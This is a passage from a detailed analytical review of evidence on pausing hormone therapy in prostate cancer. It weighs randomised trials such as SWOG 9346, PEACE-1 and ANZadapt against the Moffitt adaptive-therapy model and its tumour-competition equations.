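If the groups were of equal size, a difference of 34 in the total would arise by chance about one time in five, so the table does not show that pausing causes more deaths from cancer. But containment predicts fewer, and only FinnProstate VII found fewer, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). The SWOG 9346 figures, 80% against 73%, also count against that prediction. In the European trial, fewer cardiovascular deaths, 41 against 52, offset half of the extra cancer deaths. Pausing ADT may therefore be reasonable for some men because it spares them the harms of the treatment, whether or not it affects resistance.

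*Intermittent versus continuous androgen deprivation* (Botrel, Clark and colleagues, 2014) combined the trials, which reduces the uncertainty due to chance but mixes locally advanced, recurrent and metastatic cancer. Combining them also cannot change who was compared. According to the De-Escalate paper, all nine randomised trials of intermittent ADT admitted men to the comparison only after a period of treatment had lowered their PSA by a set amount. The Moffitt team's defence of adaptive therapy depends on what happened during that period.

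### Did induction remove the competition?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues argued that SWOG 9346 had not tested their idea. In their model, pausing treatment helps only if many sensitive cells are left to regrow, and they believe that induction, which lasted seven months (they say eight), had killed almost all of these cells before any man paused. They base this on their own computer simulations and take the fall in PSA to the normal range as confirmation. The simulations also predicted that intermittent and continuous treatment would control the cancer equally well, which they say is what happened. They object on similar grounds to a study that used fixed eight-month intervals, which in their simulations were long enough for resistant cells to take over.

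The argument is consistent with the rest of their work, because the same equations that predict a benefit from stopping abiraterone at a 50% fall in PSA also imply that seven months of full treatment is far too long. SWOG 9346 required seven months in every cycle. Someone with the model in 1995 could have predicted that this schedule would not delay resistance.

But nobody made that prediction in 1995. The Moffitt team simulated the trial after its results came out in 2013. Reproducing a known result is much weaker evidence for a model than forecasting it, particularly when, as here, the model's behaviour depends heavily on one uncertain number, the competition coefficient.

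The simulations also match the trial less well than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They predicted identical outcomes, but the men who paused treatment had an estimated 10% higher risk of death. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's results are compatible with both no increase in risk and a 20% increase, so they don't confirm the prediction.

The PSA evidence is weaker still. The median PSA before induction was a little over 40, so a fall to 4 is a drop of about 90%. If PSA measured the number of cells, a tenth of them would remain, which is not near-extinction, although PSA had fallen to 0.2 or lower in about a third of the men. ADT also lowers the PSA that surviving cells make, so a normal PSA after seven months could mean that most of the sensitive cells were dead, or that many were alive and dormant.

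What happened during the pauses suggests that many sensitive cells survived. By month 15, 78% of the men who had paused were back on treatment, presumably mostly because their PSA had risen. More than half of the men on continuous treatment stayed on it for longer than that, and they were due to stop when their cancer clearly progressed. These measures differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the regrowth came from cells that needed testosterone. The Moffitt explanation would then have to be that resistant cells increased so much in seven months that the returning sensitive cells could not suppress them. That is possible, but neither PSA nor scans can show it.

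Moffitt's next trial makes the explanation harder to defend. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) limited combined induction to at most 12 weeks to preserve sensitive cells. PSA still fell to a median of 0.09, and the eight men who needed the least treatment afterwards all had a PSA below 0.15. If a normal PSA means that the sensitive cells are nearly gone, these men did well even though theirs were nearly gone.

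A direct test would randomly assign men to a short or a long induction and then pause treatment by the same rules in both groups. The existing trials assigned men only after induction, so they can't test the explanation, which remains a reasonable hypothesis. If it is right, adaptive therapy could still work where intermittent ADT did not. Other differences between the two might matter as much. A man who pauses ADT gets his testosterone back, whereas the men in the Moffitt abiraterone trial stayed on ADT throughout. The men in that trial also had later-stage cancers, with different kinds of resistant cells.

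Even so, the randomised evidence makes a large survival gain from adaptive abiraterone less likely. Hussain and colleagues knew of no trial in which intermittent treatment had lengthened survival, so anyone who expects such a gain has to believe that the timing of the pauses would produce it.

### A-DREAM: stopping after a very long induction

The trials that established ADT with abiraterone or a similar drug as an early treatment kept men on both drugs indefinitely. A-DREAM, a phase 2 trial that Atish Choudhury of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting (abstract 5004), tested stopping both drugs in men who had responded exceptionally well. Its 78 participants had taken ADT for 18 to 24 months and the second drug for at least 12, and their PSA was below 0.2. They had been on ADT roughly three times as long as men in the induction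 phase of SWOG 9346, and their PSA was much lower.

The men had PSA and testosterone tests every three months and scans every six. They restarted treatment if their PSA reached 5, if scans showed progression or if they developed symptoms of the cancer. The main measure was the share of men who, 18 months after stopping, were still off treatment and had a testosterone level of at least 150 nanograms per decilitre, high enough to reverse many side effects of ADT. The researchers had decided that a share above 30% would justify further trials.

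CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) reports that 32 of the 78 men (41%) met that standard. Another 13 were off treatment at 18 months without having recovered their testosterone. The median time off treatment was 24.5 months. After a median follow-up of 26.9 months, the men's situations were as follows:

| Situation | Men |
|---|---|
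| Still off treatment | 30 |
| Restarted the original drugs after meeting the criteria | 29 |
| Restarted them before meeting the criteria | 5 |
| Started a different treatment, such as radiotherapy | 7 |
| Left the trial before any further treatment | 6 |
| Died of prostate cancer before any further treatment | 1 |

Men whose cancer had been more extensive were about three times as likely to need treatment again at any given time. Men who had received radiotherapy to their metastases were less than half as likely to need it as those who had not. Four men died, and Choudhury said in a talk published by the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that three of them died of causes other than prostate cancer: influenza, a heart attack and a bone marrow disease. He concluded that a treatment holiday is "a reasonable consideration" for men who respond this well.

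The result is good news for men who want a break, and it shows that a long pause is still possible after a long induction. The men who stayed off treatment for two years cannot have had many fast-growing resistant cells at the start of the pause. Castration-resistant cells grow with or without ADT, so large numbers of them would soon have shown up in PSA tests or scans.

The trial had no control group, so it could not establish whether the pause delayed resistance. Men with a PSA below 0.2 after two years of treatment would probably have done well on continuous treatment too. Testing for a delay requires comparing the time until the drugs stop working, counted from the same starting point, in men who pause and men who don't. Two years after stopping, 95% of the A-DREAM participants were alive, and 80.7% were alive without progression on scans. But these data are immature, and the SWOG 9346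 curves took at least four years to diverge.

The length of the interval also depends heavily on a man's PSA when treatment stops and the level at which it restarts. A PSA that doubles every three months takes about 14 months to rise from 0.2 to 5. At the same speed, a SWOG 9346 patient who paused at a PSA of 4 would reach 20 in 7 months, and a man on the Moffitt abiraterone schedule who stopped at half his starting level would return to his starting level in 3. These three men could have equally aggressive, equally sensitive cancers. Slow recovery of testosterone lengthens the interval further, and a third of the A-DREAM participants had not reached a testosterone level of 150 by 18 months.

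Containment doesn't explain the long intervals either. The median PSA before treatment was 19, so at 0.2 it had fallen by about 99%. Even allowing for cells that had only stopped making PSA, tumours this small would have plenty of room to grow in the Moffitt equations, so sensitive cells would barely slow resistant ones. More likely, these men could stop treatment for so long because so little cancer was left. A-DREAM therefore supports treating as hard as possible and only then stopping, which is close to the reverse of Gatenby's strategy. No trial has compared the two.

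### PEACE-1 and the case for treating harder

The strongest evidence for treating hard and early comes from PEACE-1, whose long-term results Karim Fizazi presented at the European Society for Medical Oncology's congress in October 2026. The trial enrolled 1,173 men whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis and was still castration-sensitive (HealthDay, 2026). All of them received ADT, with or without the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, and the researchers randomly assigned them to add abiraterone, radiotherapy, both or neither. After a median of 7.7 years, the hazard ratio for death with abiraterone was 0.75.

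Europa Press' *Combinar abiraterona con privación androgénica y docetaxel mejora la supervivencia* gives a median survival of 6.1 years with abiraterone and 4.6 years without it. Among the 710 men who also had docetaxel, the medians were 6.2 and 4.4 years, and 40.3% of those given abiraterone were alive at eight years, against 27.1% of those not given it. The benefit was clearest in men with extensive disease. In men with less disease, the medians were 7.8 and 6.2 years, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Severe high blood pressure was more common with abiraterone, affecting 21% of men against 14%. Johnson & Johnson, which sells branded abiraterone, helped fund the trial.

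Van de Weerdt and colleagues had objected that earlier trials mostly compared early abiraterone with no abiraterone. That objection largely doesn't apply to PEACE-1, because 86% of the men in its control groups whose cancer progressed went on to receive abiraterone or another drug of its class. The trial therefore comes much closer to comparing early with late use, and early use was better by about a year and a half.

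This does not contradict the Moffitt model. Patients in both groups took their drugs continuously, so PEACE-1 did not test whether pausing the same drugs would have worked better or worse. Abiraterone also suppresses cells that survive ADT by making their own testosterone, so the model would predict longer survival with both drugs too.

It does count against a looser version of containment, in which doctors hold back their strongest drugs in the belief that early use only breeds resistance sooner. If that effect were large, the men who got abiraterone later should have caught up, but they did not.

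PEACE-1 also means that being wrong about pauses would do more harm. When Gatenby's argument first appeared, a man with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer who paused treatment was pausing ADT, but today he may be pausing a combination that lengthens life by well over a year. It is unknown how much of that gain depends on staying on the drugs after the first two years, because the trials that established the combinations did not stop them in men who were doing well.

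## What have later adaptive trials found, and is a randomised answer coming?

The Moffitt team has tried early pauses with the drug combinations that men now receive when their cancer first spreads, in one small trial without a control group. SWOG 9346, A-DREAM and PEACE-1 did not test this. Dutch and Australian doctors are running ANZadapt, a randomised trial of the kind Mistry asked for, in men like those in the original abiraterone trial.

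### Early pauses in castration-sensitive disease

Between April 2019 and June 2021, Zhang and colleagues enrolled men who had just started treatment for metastatic, castration-sensitive cancer and had no symptoms (NCT03511196). The men first received 12 to 16 weeks of ADT by injection, with a second hormone drug for 8 to 12 of those weeks. Seven took abiraterone, eight enzalutamide and one apalutamide, which, like enzalutamide, blocks the androgen receptor. Men whose PSA fell by more than 75% then stopped all treatment.

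After that, he had PSA and testosterone tests every six weeks and scans every 18 weeks. He restarted treatment when his PSA or his scans met the usual definition of progression, and his testosterone level determined which drugs he took:

| Testosterone at progression (ng/dL) | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Injections only |
| 50 to 100 | Second drug only; add injections if PSA has not halved after six weeks |
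| Below 50 | Both |

A man with testosterone above 100 may only need it lowered again, so he can keep the second drug in reserve. Each man stopped treatment again once his PSA had halved, and the cycles continued until scans showed progression while he was taking both drugs.

By August 2022, after a median follow-up of 26 months, 2 of the 16 evaluable men had progressed on scans, both at 28 months from their first injection. PSA had progressed during treatment in those two and in two others, between 12.4 and 28 months. Too few men had progressed to calculate a median time to progression. Severe side effects were rare, and Zhang and colleagues attributed only one, a case of high blood pressure, to a second hormone drug. Testosterone rose above 200 within three months of stopping in 10 of the 16, whereas a third of the A-DREAM participants had not reached 150 after 18 months. Faster recovery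 benefits these men regardless of how the pauses affect resistance.

The trial's main aim was to find out whether men would stay on such a schedule for a year. Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeded, because none of the 16 had progressed on scans at 12 months. But they counted a man as evaluable only once he had followed the protocol for 12 months, so every evaluable man had stayed for a year. They told the journal's reviewers that they had left out a seventeenth man because he refused to restart the injections when his PSA rose. Including him gives 16 of 17, which is still a good result. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, warn that patients may be uneasy about pausing treatment. Men who have paused ADT can also be unwilling to restart it.

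The trial had no control group, so it is hard to say whether two progressions in 16 men is better than usual. Van de Weerdt and colleagues list a median of 4.46 years to radiographic progression or death for men in PEACE-1 who took abiraterone with ADT and docetaxel. At a constant risk, about 29% of such men would have progressed or died by 26 months, or four or five in 16. Two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in nine. The Moffitt patients also had better prospects, because only 4 of the 16 had metastases at first diagnosis, compared with all the men in PEACE-1, and none could join unless his PSA had fallen by more than 75%. As in the abiraterone trial, progression during a pause led to retreatment and did not end a man's time in the trial. The result is therefore compatible with pauses that help, make no difference, or do some harm.

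### Did the short induction keep the sensitive cells?

Zhang and colleagues intended the short induction to spare sensitive cells, but PSA fell by more than 90% in every man, with the median dropping from 8.5 to 0.09. Their interpretation of SWOG 9346 implies that such a large fall left few sensitive cells.

The rule for restarting treatment also kept the tumours small. Under the standard definition of PSA progression, a man whose PSA is this low restarts once it has risen by 2, so these 16 men would restart at between about 2.0 and 3.1. In practice this was nearly a fixed threshold, although Zhang and colleagues contrast their rule with the fixed PSA thresholds of earlier trials.

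A copy of the registry entry on the site Syfrah gives a different rule, restarting when PSA reaches twice its baseline. If baseline means the level before treatment, the median man would have restarted at 17 instead of about 2.1. That would have been much closer to containment as Gatenby described it.

The Moffitt equations give a rough estimate of the competition a tumour this small could provide. If the median man began with about 9,000 sensitive cells and PSA tracked their number, he would have had about 2,250 when he restarted treatment. Sensitive cells hold resistant ones back only above a threshold, which is 1,667 cells if the competition coefficient is 6 and 5,000 if it is 2. With a coefficient of 6, competition might just work at the end of his pause, but it would fail for most of the pause, when his tumour was smaller. The man with the highest starting PSA, 46, would have restarted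 at about 3.1 with 600 sensitive cells, too few for either threshold. These figures are crude because cells make more PSA when testosterone returns, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

If keeping sensitive cells were what mattered, one might expect the men with the deepest falls in PSA to do worst. They did best:

| Lowest PSA after induction | Men | Median length of first pause | On ADT less than 40% of the time | PSA progression on treatment |
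|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 10 | 5.4 months | 8 | 1 |
| 0.17 or above | 6 | 2.8 months | 0 | 3 |

As in A-DREAM, the restart rule explains some of this difference. A PSA of 0.02 has to double nearly seven times to reach the restart level, while a PSA of 0.85 has to double less than twice, so at the same growth rate the first man's pause lasts several times as long. Men with slower cancers may also have needed less treatment on any schedule. In reply to a reviewer, Zhang and colleagues reported that men with a Gleason score of 3+4, which indicates less aggressive cancer, used significantly less of the second drug.

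The last column of the table is more direct evidence about resistance than the length of the pauses. It also favours the men with the lowest PSA, though it includes only four progressions. The two longest pauses, 17.5 and 13 months, were in men whose scans showed no remaining cancer after induction. Zhang and colleagues think such men benefited most, but a tumour too small to see on a scan has few sensitive cells to hold back resistant ones. These results don't rule out the theory. A deep response may simply identify the most treatable cancers, and those men might have lasted longer still after an even shorter induction, though the trial gives no sign of that.

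Five of the 16 men had earlier received at least six months of ADT alongside radiotherapy, and these five included all four whose PSA progressed on treatment, so this history looks like an important risk factor. That fits poorly with the idea that resistant cells are at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. The registered entry rules required these men to have been off ADT for at least a year, which in the Moffitt model is long enough for sensitive cells to displace resistant ones. One possible explanation is that radiotherapy left too few sensitive cells to compete. Another is that a cancer that returns after both treatments was probably more aggressive to begin with.

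The trial also provides a first look at the resistant cells. In the two men who progressed on scans, the team analysed circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA), fragments that cancer cells shed into the blood. One man had the androgen receptor mutation T878A, numbered T877A in older papers, and the other had extra copies of the receptor gene. Both changes help the receptor stay active. In the three-type model behind the trial, the resistant cells have no androgen receptor, so neither finding matches that kind of resistance. The test could have missed receptor-negative cells, but any model of these men's cancers needs to include cells that resist the drugs while still using the receptor.

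Zhang and colleagues planned to follow the men for longer. The registry entry, as updated in December 2025, listed September 2026 as the final completion date and the 2022 paper as the only publication.

### ANZadapt

ANZadapt (NCT05393791) compares adaptive and continuous treatment in men with metastatic castration-resistant cancer. Leiden University Medical Center runs it with ANZUP, an Australian and New Zealand research group for urological cancers. They planned to enrol 168 men, half of them in the Netherlands. The Anticancer Fund, a Belgian charity, paid for the trial and describes it in *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer*.

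In ANZadapt, each man and his doctor choose abiraterone or enzalutamide, and he is then randomised equally to continuous or adaptive treatment. The adaptive group stops and restarts the drug at the same PSA levels as in the Moffitt abiraterone trial. The Dutch register entry, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* (2022), does not mention waiting for scans to confirm the response, the delay that Zhang and colleagues blamed for many of the failures at Moffitt. ANZadapt may therefore test their theory better than their own trial did.

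ANZadapt also fixes the main weaknesses of the Moffitt comparison. The men join before their first dose, so nobody's result includes months in which he could not have failed. Randomisation balances the groups for both the choice of drug and metastases in organs such as the liver. Both groups have scans and give blood for ctDNA analysis every 12 weeks. The blood tests could show whether mutations linked to resistance become rarer during pauses, as the theory predicts.

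Recruitment was slow. The trial opened in November 2022 and originally required a PSA of at least 10. In June 2024, ANZUP (2024) told participating clinics in a newsletter that it had lowered the minimum to 2, after many clinics reported that the higher threshold kept patients out. The trial had recruited 29 men by then. By August 2026, the *ANZadapt* page on ANZUP's website listed the trial as in follow-up, which normally means that recruitment has closed. ANZUP's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) had not listed it that way as of 31 March. The page gives the Australian and New Zealand target of 84 men but not the number who joined. DecenTrialz's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* gives the registered completion date as 10 November 2027, so full results are unlikely before 2028.

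### What counts as failure

The main outcome is time until treatment fails. Clinical Trials Finder's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* defines failure as death from any cause or, while the man is on treatment, at least two of radiographic, PSA and clinical progression. Requiring two events makes the result less sensitive to one misleading PSA test or one doctor's judgement, which is useful because everyone knows which schedule each man is on.

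But the phrase "while on treatment" gives the adaptive group an advantage. A man on continuous therapy can fail at any time, while a man who is pausing can fail only by dying. If his scans or symptoms worsen during a pause, he restarts the drug, and his PSA level at that point becomes his new baseline. PSA progression then counts only after he has been on the drug for at least eight weeks. If a man's cancer is fully resistant by the time he begins a three-month pause, his PSA progression cannot count until about five months after the pause begins. In the continuous group, it would count as soon as his PSA met the definition.

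As in the Moffitt trial, the primary outcome measures how long the drug keeps working, not how long a man goes without his cancer growing, and the design alone could produce a gain of a few months. Radiographic progression-free survival and overall survival are secondary outcomes. Overall survival is the fairest comparison because pausing treatment cannot delay the recording of a death, but by the end of 2027 there will be fewer deaths than treatment failures.

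### What 168 men can show

The register entries do not explain why the investigators chose 168 men, but the usual formula gives a good idea of what the trial can detect. If all 168 joined at a steady rate until mid-2026, and the median time to failure is about 20 months, roughly 120 men will have failed by November 2027. The table gives the chance of a statistically significant result for different true benefits, assuming that the hazard ratio stays constant:

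| Time to failure on adaptive therapy | Hazard ratio | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% longer | 0.77 | 30% |
| 50% longer | 0.67 | 60% |
| 67% longer | 0.60 | 80% |
| Twice as long | 0.50 | 97% |
| 2.3 times as long, as in the Moffitt medians | 0.43 | Over 99% |

If adaptive therapy works as well as the Moffitt trial suggested, ANZadapt will almost certainly detect the benefit. But it would probably miss a gain of 30%, which patients would still value.

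These chances are somewhat optimistic, because ANZadapt randomises men before anyone knows whether their PSA will halve. In COU-AA-302, PSA did not halve in 38% of men on abiraterone. Such men would never pause treatment in the adaptive group, so they would take the drug every day, as in the continuous group. If pausing doubled the time to failure in the other 62%, the gain across the whole group would be only about 50%, and the chance of a significant result would fall from 97% to about 65%. The investigators could reasonably compare only the men whose PSA halved in each group, because both groups have the same treatment until that point.

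Even if the trial found a hazard ratio of exactly 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.70 to 1.43. A 43% higher rate of failure would still be possible, so the trial could not establish that pausing is safe. SWOG 9346, which was almost ten times as large, could not establish this either.

The investigators expect to succeed. According to the Dutch register entry, adaptive therapy is "very unlikely" to do worse than continuous therapy. In the 2024 newsletter the study chair, Craig Gedye, wrote that it was "fantastic to finally be proving the survival benefit of evolutionary therapy", more than two years before ANZUP moved the trial into follow-up. That confidence is hard to justify after SWOG 9346, and it matters more than usual in a trial where doctors know which patients are pausing treatment.

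### Fewer men for the original schedule

ANZadapt accepts men who have had docetaxel but excludes anyone who has already taken abiraterone, enzalutamide or a similar drug. These hormone drugs are now used earlier in the disease, so the group to which the trial's results will apply is shrinking. The original schedule would not help a man whose cancer became resistant while he was taking abiraterone, because there is no responsive phase left to extend. A positive result in 2028 would apply directly to men who did not get these drugs early because of where they live, the cost or their doctor's preference.

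For everyone else, the question is whether to pause treatment much earlier, in castration-sensitive disease, and the Moffitt trial of 16 men is the closest evidence. On the same assumptions, a randomised trial of 168 such men would reach 120 failures after an average follow-up of about three years if the median time to failure is 20 months. It would take about eight years if the median is 4.46 years, as it was for radiographic progression on the full combination in PEACE-1. Enrolling many more men would shorten the trial but require much more money than a charity-funded phase 2 trial has.

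MedPath's *A Study of an Intermittent ADT Approach With Apalutamide Monotherapy* describes a large phase 3 trial in castration-sensitive disease, sponsored by Janssen and no longer recruiting. The participants are men whose PSA is below 0.2 after six months of apalutamide and ADT. As the title indicates, they pause ADT but keep taking apalutamide. The trial tests whether radiographic progression-free survival is no worse and whether men have fewer hot flushes. Pausing ADT could make treatment easier to live with, but because the men never stop apalutamide, the trial will not show whether stopping both drugs early delays resistance.

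### Other cancers

Wu and colleagues consider the lack of a marker like PSA one of the main obstacles to adaptive therapy in other cancers, and see ctDNA as the most promising substitute. Two trials are testing ctDNA as a guide to adaptive therapy in advanced melanoma with a BRAF mutation (NCT03543969 and NCT06470880). ctDNA can show how much cancer there is and which mutations are becoming more common, so doctors could detect resistance before the tumour grows.

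ACTOv, a randomised trial in ovarian cancer, follows the same line of research as mouse experiments by Hockings and colleagues. It is closer to Gatenby's original experiment than any of the prostate trials are, because it adjusts the dose of a chemotherapy drug, whereas they switch a drug fully on or off. Investigators have also extended adaptive therapy to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

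Moffitt has gone further with its Evolutionary Tumor Board, in which doctors, biologists and mathematical modellers design a treatment plan for one patient at a time. This is a sensible way to test whether a hospital can use such models in practice, but it gives only weak evidence on whether they help, because every patient gets a different plan and there are no similar patients on standard treatment for comparison.

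The most relevant human evidence on whether resistant cells are at a disadvantage without the drug may come from bowel cancer, in trials that did not set out to test adaptive therapy. Wu and colleagues cite CHRONOS, which used ctDNA to identify patients whose resistant cells had receded during a break from drugs that block the growth receptor EGFR, and who could then be treated successfully with the same type of drug again. Containment needs this pattern, but it did not occur in every patient, and the mutations that make bowel cancers resistant to EGFR drugs are not the ones that make prostate cancers resistant to abiraterone.

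## Under what conditions does containment beat continuous treatment?

No randomised trial of adaptive therapy in prostate cancer has reported results yet, so most of what researchers know about when it should work comes from mathematical models and mice. In the most optimistic analysis, Moffitt's own, Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the men who progressed had been overtreated and that every man on continuous abiraterone would have done better with pauses. Fitting the team's competition equations to the men's PSA doesn't establish either conclusion.

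### Fitting the model to PSA

The team first estimated the growth rates directly from PSA. For sensitive cells, it averaged the men's rates of PSA growth before abiraterone, which gave 1.56% a day. For resistant cells, it used the rate at which PSA rose after progression in the comparison cohort, which was 0.91% a day. These estimates assume that nearly all the cells were sensitive before treatment and nearly all were resistant after progression.

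In the second step, a computer searched for the values of the remaining unknowns that brought the simulated PSA curves closest to the real ones. The scaling factor b and the competition coefficient aRS had to be the same for every man, and only the starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells could differ. The best fit had a scaling factor of 8 and a competition coefficient of about 6, three times the value the team had assumed before the trial.

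Limiting the number of unknowns was sensible, because a model with separate growth rates and coefficients for each man could match almost any PSA record. The simulated curves followed most men's PSA closely but fitted two adaptive patients and one man in the comparison cohort poorly. Zhang and colleagues could have improved those three fits by giving the men their own values, but they would then have had to do the same for everyone.

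Nobody counted the cells, so a close fit does not show that they existed in the fitted numbers. An early rise in PSA would look much the same if sensitive cells had changed type during treatment or the surviving cells had begun to make more PSA.

### How full were the tumours?

The scaling factor affects how full the tumours must have been at the start, as a share of the most cells they could hold. The measured growth of 1.56% a day is what remains after crowding has slowed the cells. According to the published equations, sensitive cells in an almost empty tumour would grow by 8 × 1.56%, or 12.5%, a day. To grow at only 1.56%, the tumour must have an eighth of its room left, so it would be 88% full. This would suit containment very well, since sensitive cells suppress resistant ones most strongly in a crowded tumour.

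But the team does not seem to have used the published growth rates. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, reran the model and matched the output of Moffitt's public code almost exactly for all 32 men with available data. They used base growth rates a sixth of the published ones, and had abiraterone lower the ceiling for sensitive cells by 95% instead of 90%. With these values, sensitive cells in an empty tumour grow by 2.1% a day, and a tumour growing by 1.56% a day is only 25% full. Such a tumour takes about two weeks to halve on abiraterone, which is more believable than the one day the published rates imply.

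Their simulations of continuous treatment also rule out very full tumours. All 32 simulated men progressed, meaning that the tumour grew to 20% above its starting size. A tumour that was more than 83% full at the start would have run out of room before growing that much.

The tumour's starting size matters a great deal. The table gives the change in resistant cells over one perfectly timed cycle, in which treatment stops as soon as the tumour has halved and restarts as soon as it has regrown. It uses the values in the public code, a competition coefficient of 6 and a tumour in which resistant cells are still rare.

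| How full the tumour is before treatment | Change in resistant cells per cycle |
|---|---|
| 20% | +11% |
| 25% | −5% |
| 40% | −39% |
| 60% | −73% |
| 88% | −98% |

Zhang and colleagues wrote that three or four well-timed cycles could bring resistant cells close to zero, which is true of tumours that start well over half full. In a tumour that starts 25% full, four perfectly timed cycles would remove less than a fifth of the resistant cells, and in one that starts below about 23%, they would increase even with perfect timing.

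### Were the men who progressed overtreated?

Some men did stop abiraterone late because their doctors waited for scans. But the fitted model assumes the same strong competition between cancer cells in every man, so it can explain progression only by many resistant cells at the start or badly timed treatment. A man's resistant cells might instead have competed better than other men's, or new ones might have appeared during treatment. The model leaves out both possibilities, so the fit would attribute progression to timing even if one of them were the cause.

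The effect of stopping late also depends on the tumour's starting size. In a tumour that starts 25% full, resistant cells fall by 5% if treatment stops when the tumour has shrunk to half its size, but rise by about 60% if treatment continues until it has shrunk to a quarter. In a tumour that starts 60% full, the same delay does no harm, and resistant cells still fall by more than three-quarters in that cycle. Late stopping is most dangerous in the smaller tumours, and resistant cells nearly disappear only in the larger ones. Both claims could be right about different men, but the trial did not measure which men had which kind of tumour.

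Moffitt's later trial in castration-sensitive disease also gives little support to the claim, since the men whose PSA fell furthest did best.

### Why one schedule cannot stand in for another

To conclude that the men on continuous treatment would have done better with pauses, the team had to predict how the tumours would behave on a schedule the men never followed. The mathematician Alexander Browning, with Crossley and colleagues, examined the general problem of making such predictions in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (2026). They used a similar model of competition between sensitive and resistant cells, and asked which of its parameters can be inferred from each schedule.

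Under continuous treatment, the natural growth rate of the sensitive cells and the strength of the drug affect the PSA curve only in combination. Suppose one man's sensitive cells grow by 2.7% a day without the drug, and the drug cuts that growth by 80%. Another man's grow by 1.08% a day without it, and the drug cuts that growth by 50%. On the drug, both populations grow by 0.54% a day, so the two men's PSA records would look identical, however much data was collected. During a pause, the first man's cells would grow two and a half times as fast as the second's.

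Adaptive treatment lets us observe sensitive cells both on and off the drug, which solves that problem but creates another. If the schedule works, resistant cells stay rare and hardly affect PSA, so PSA measurements provide little information about how fast these cells grow. Browning and colleagues prove that this information falls with the square of the resistant share, so a share one-tenth as large gives one-hundredth of the information. Data from the men in whom adaptive therapy works best are therefore the least useful for estimating how they would have fared on continuous treatment.

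| Schedule that supplied the data | Can the fit predict adaptive treatment? | Can it predict continuous treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | No | No |
| Continuous | No | Yes |
| Adaptive | Yes | Not reliably |
| Intermittent, with pauses long enough to reveal both cell types | Yes | Yes |

The Moffitt model has much the same problem. In a man on continuous abiraterone, sensitive cells soon become few and stay few, so his PSA gives almost no information about how strongly they could have suppressed resistant cells. The estimated coefficient of 6 must come almost entirely from the men who paused treatment. Zhang and colleagues then applied it to everyone. A coefficient that high almost guarantees that simulated pauses will help. Browning and colleagues make the same point about their own results, where the benefit of adaptive therapy follows directly from assuming that the cells compete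 and that resistance carries a disadvantage.

Slight errors in the equations themselves can also cause problems. Browning and colleagues simulated a tumour in which the drug halves the growth of resistant cells, then fitted a model that assumes it has no effect on them. The model matched the PSA record from adaptive treatment well, but its predictions for other schedules were unreliable.

For example, suppose that resistant cells grow by 1% a day off the drug and 0.5% a day on it, and that a man takes the drug half the time. A single growth rate fitted to his data will be about 0.75% a day. This is 50% too high for continuous treatment, so the simulated resistant cells take over too soon. Moffitt estimated its rate from men on continuous treatment, and the corresponding error is that resistant cells grow too slowly during simulated pauses. Both errors make adaptive therapy look better than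 it is, as long as resistant cells are growing at all. Some resistance to abiraterone could well be partial, because many resistant tumours still depend on the androgen receptor.

The claim that every man would have benefited fails under a different definition of progression. Xie and colleagues simulated the Moffitt rule on the 32 fitted men, with decisions every 28 days, and counted a tumour as progressing once it was 20% above its starting size, whether or not the man was on the drug at the time. The rule delayed progression by more than three months in 17 men but hastened it by more than three months in nine.

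The harm comes from growth between visits. A tumour that grows by 1.56% a day grows by 20% in 12 days, so a man whose PSA is just below the restart level at one visit can pass the limit long before the next. This could harm men with few resistant cells the most, because continuous treatment would have controlled their cancers for longer.

In the Moffitt trial and ANZadapt, growth during a pause in treatment mostly doesn't count as progression. When Xie and colleagues counted progression only during treatment, the average time to progression under the Moffitt rule rose from 29.6 to 52.6 months in their simulated patients. A cruder rule, which gives the drug only when PSA is at or above its starting level, did slightly better, at 53.8 months. A computer program trained to choose the best schedule did no better than the cruder rule. Measured this way, careful timing had no advantage over giving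 as little drug as the rules allow.

### How crowding slows resistant cells

The general theory does not depend on Moffitt's estimates. Crowding slows the growth of resistant cells in a larger tumour, even if resistance itself does not make them less fit. If crowding were all that mattered, doctors should keep the tumour as large as the patient can safely tolerate.

Crowding is much more powerful if cells also die regularly, a process called turnover. A 2021 paper by Strobl and colleagues makes this argument in its title, *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*. Browning and colleagues use the same model, in which resistant cells change in number according to

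dR/dt = λR·R·(1 − N/K) − γ·R

Here λR is the rate at which resistant cells divide when they have plenty of room, N is the total number of cells, K is the most cells the tumour can hold, and γ is the death rate. Crowding slows division but does not change the death rate, so in a crowded tumour deaths cancel most of the remaining growth. For cells that divide at 2.7% a day, the table compares a tumour kept at half its maximum size with one that treatment has shrunk to 5%.

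| Assumption | Daily growth of resistant cells, tumour 50% full | Tumour 5% full | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cell death, no cost of resistance | 1.35% | 2.57% | 1.9 |
| 0.81% of cells die each day, no cost | 0.54% | 1.76% | 3.3 |
| Same death rate, and resistant cells divide 25% more slowly | 0.20% | 1.11% | 5.5 |

With enough turnover, containment can slow the growth of resistant cells considerably even if resistance has no cost, but it can make them decline only if there is a cost. In the second row, resistant cells stop increasing only when the tumour is 70% full, which is also the largest size that sensitive cells can maintain. In the third row, the cost of resistance makes them decline once the tumour is more than 60% full, while sensitive cells can still keep it up to 70% full.

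Instead of a separate death rate, the Moffitt equations give sensitive cells a stronger competitive effect, which also lets resistant cells decline. It would be hard to tell from PSA alone which description is closer to the truth.

### When full-dose treatment is better

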